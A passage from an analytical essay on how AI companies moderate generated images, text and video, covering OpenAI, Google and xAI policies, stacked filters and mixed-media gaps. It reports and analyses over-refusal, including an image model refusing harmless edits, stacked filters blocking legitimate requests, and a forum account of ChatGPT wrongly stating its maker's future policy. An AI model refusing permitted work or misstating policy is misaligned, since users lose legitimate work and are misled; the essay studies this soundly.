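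- Nobody sees what a refusal prevents. A harmful picture may end up in the news, but a useful one that the system refused to make never exists.

Her last point describes a real bias. A company that counts only complaints about harmful outputs will keep lowering its cut-off, because its records contain harms and almost no benefits. But one weakness in her argument is that the people harmed by a picture often aren't the users whose creativity she wants to trust. If a user is delighted with an image of a classmate, the company can't infer from this how the classmate would feel.

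Her team also found that some refusals were insulting. An earlier model had declined to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. The team tried to separate its own discomfort from the potential for real-world harm. It didn't ban swastikas outright, because they appear in educational and cultural material. It also worked on better ways to identify hateful uses. It chose the stricter option where minors were involved.

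OpenAI made an opt-out list for public figures so that it wouldn't have to decide who was important enough to protect. A politician on the list could presumably block a satirical picture as well as a fake photograph of a bribe, but has no such veto over a satirical poem. Sorell's objection to de Ruiter's principle, that few politicians are willing to be mocked, also applies to the list. Private people, by contrast, have little reason to join a list until somebody has already made a picture of them. A reader asked Jang in the comments about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

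Jang says the more permissive policy also depended on "more precise technical levers". A company that can't tell an educational swastika from a hateful one has to refuse both or allow both. Better detectors reduce the need for such broad rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) announced a new detection tool for child sexual abuse material in November.

### Google and xAI

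Google organises its guidelines for the Gemini app by subject. For example, Gemini shouldn't produce material that sexualises children or guides to building weapons. Google aims to avoid outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offense". OpenAI's image team was trying not to count offence on its own. The two companies could therefore reach different decisions about the same rude cartoon even if they agreed on how much harm it would do.

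The filters for Google's business customers are more specific. Google Cloud describes one that detects photorealistic depictions of celebrities, so it should flag a photorealistic picture of a famous politician taking a bribe but not a cartoon of the same scene. The filter for sexual content has no such condition. Google therefore appears to filter by realism when the danger is that people will believe a fake, and by topic when a drawing could also do harm.

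Google's celebrity filter doesn't cover people who aren't famous. It might not block a fake photograph of a local councillor taking a bribe, which could ruin her career. Customers can also set the system to block any person or face. That would protect the councillor, but it would also prevent a travel company from illustrating a brochure with invented tourists.

An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* was much more general. It let a user do as they liked as long as they were "a good human", obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected the company's guardrails. Such a policy covers every medium but relies on users to behave well, and many Grok users did not do so in January 2026. The ban on revealing clothing that X then announced was far more specific.

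### How a system stops an image request

Google's Vertex AI, a platform for businesses that build on its models, can stop an image request in three ways:

1. The model itself refuses. It usually replies in text that it can't generate unsafe images.
2. A filter examines the prompt and blocks it.
3. A filter examines the finished image and withholds it from the user.

The third check is necessary because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture. A user might ask for a beach party and get a nude. The prompt check is still useful because it can catch a purpose that isn't visible in the picture. A portrait of a woman looks innocent unless you know the user asked for "my ex, so I can pretend she's on a dating site".

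According to Google Cloud, its filters for hate, violence, sexual content and celebrities examine both the prompt and the image, while those for dangerous content and personal information examine only the prompt. The prompt-only filters could therefore miss an image containing a home address or a labelled diagram of a weapon that was not in the prompt. Broader filters for "prohibited content" and "other" safety issues do examine images and might catch some of these.

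Using several checks in a row makes a system safer, but also stricter than its written rules. Suppose each of three checks misses 20 percent of abusive requests and wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated, the checks let through only 8 of every 1,000 abusive requests (1,000 × 0.2³) but block 59 of every 1,000 harmless ones (1,000 × (1 − 0.98³)). If they all make the same mistakes, they let through 200 abusive requests and block only 20 harmless ones. Checks that make different mistakes therefore stop more abuse, but they also block more harmless requests.

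Text can go through the same kinds of check, but a chat model has more options when it writes an answer itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about sex on a train, and the model writes a version without explicit detail. In another, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, and the model declines but offers to explain how engineers approach remote activation in ordinary products. Because users get part of what they wanted, they lose less when the model misjudges a request. For unsafe image requests, Google Cloud describes only refusals and blocks. A developer could offer a milder picture instead, such as the black-and-white wound discussed earlier, and users would then lose less under strict image rules.

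A moderation system could also score how severe an output is and let the developer choose the score at which to block it. A developer that used one scale for text and images would still have to decide whether to use one threshold. Suppose reviewers score violence from 0 to 7, and the system blocks anything that scores 4 or more. If they give a written stabbing and a photorealistic one the same score because the events are equally violent, the scores reflect only the subject matter, and a developer might reasonably block images at 3. If they score the image higher because it is more upsetting, the scores already include the effect of the medium, and lowering the threshold for images would count that effect twice.

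### Weapons and malware

For dangerous instructions, a stricter rule for images than for text would be a mistake. The harm comes from somebody following the steps, and text conveys most kinds of steps at least as well as images do.

Malware is the clearest example of harmful output that is easier to use as text, because code is already text. A user can copy written code into a file and run it. If the code arrives as a picture, the user first has to convert it back into text, and one misread character may break it. A voice reading out 500 lines of code would be close to useless. OpenAI forbids precise quantities, temperatures and durations in a recipe for methamphetamine, and these are also easy to write down. In a typed conversation, the user can also ask why a step failed and get a correction, which a single picture can't provide.

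A drawing can show how parts fit together more clearly than a page of prose, and a video can show a hand movement that is hard to put into words. So images need the same limit as text, and that limit should depend on whether the output would help somebody carry out the task.

The Spec bans detailed, actionable steps for causing serious harm. Unlike the rule on erotica and gore, this ban has no exception for historical or educational requests. The Spec allows general information, so a model may explain what methamphetamine is and why it is dangerous, or confirm that the US government regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen.

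The Spec's rule on political persuasion doesn't depend on the medium either. OpenAI allows a persuasive speech for a candidate but forbids a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities, or posts that exploit the economic anxieties of young British adults. The rule targets manipulation of particular people and groups. However, chatbots seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which doesn't require knowing anything about them. The rule could therefore stop the letter and still allow a much more persuasive conversation.

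### Blocked art, education and news

The Spec's exceptions for art, science, history and news are only useful if the system can recognise when they apply. A user who asks for a story can explain that it is for a novel, and the model can take that into account. A filter that checks only the finished picture cannot detect that an image of a wound is for a first-aid course or that a naked figure is for an anatomy lesson. A company's image product may therefore refuse more legitimate work than its text product, even if the company writes the same rule for both.

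*OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complains that the company is "sterilizing" art that its own policy permits. When one user there asked ChatGPT about the promised adult content, it answered that OpenAI would never allow explicit material again. This is weak evidence about how often the system blocks art, and a model's prediction about its maker's future policy is very unreliable. But OpenAI says a model may not match its Model Spec because the company writes the document up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, training can lag behind, and no training process covers every situation.

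A blocked picture is easier to replace in some fields than in others. A historian can describe a massacre if the system won't illustrate it, but a nursing student can't properly learn to recognise a rash from a paragraph. For news, a refusal may even be useful, because an editor rarely needs a photorealistic picture of a real event that no camera recorded, and readers could mistake it for evidence. A labelled diagram of where people were standing would usually serve readers better. A rule that treated all "news images" alike would either block the diagram or allow the fake photograph.

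### Outputs that mix media

Medium-based rules also leave gaps when a user combines outputs. Suppose somebody asks for a photorealistic picture of a polling station with its doors locked, then for a short notice saying that flooding has closed the station and that voting will continue tomorrow. He says the notice is for a training exercise. An image filter could reasonably pass the picture, which shows no violence, sex or celebrities, and a text filter could reasonably pass the notice, but together they could keep people from voting.

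If the user asks for the picture and the notice in one conversation, the system can catch this by judging them together. If he makes them with different companies' products, neither company sees both. A stricter rule for images wouldn't help much, because the picture of the locked doors is harmless by itself and he could photograph a closed building instead. The false statement is in the notice, so a developer has the best chance of preventing the harm there.

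Separate thresholds for each medium are hard to apply to a single file that combines them. A video of a politician walking into a hotel may be innocent until a narrator says that he is going to collect a bribe. Reviewers who assess the pictures and the soundtrack separately would have to put them back together to see the accusation. A company with different thresholds for audio and video must also decide which one applies. Choosing the stricter one is safe, but a user could then be refused a narrated video even though the system would have made the silent video and the recording separately, and the user could join them in a few minutes.
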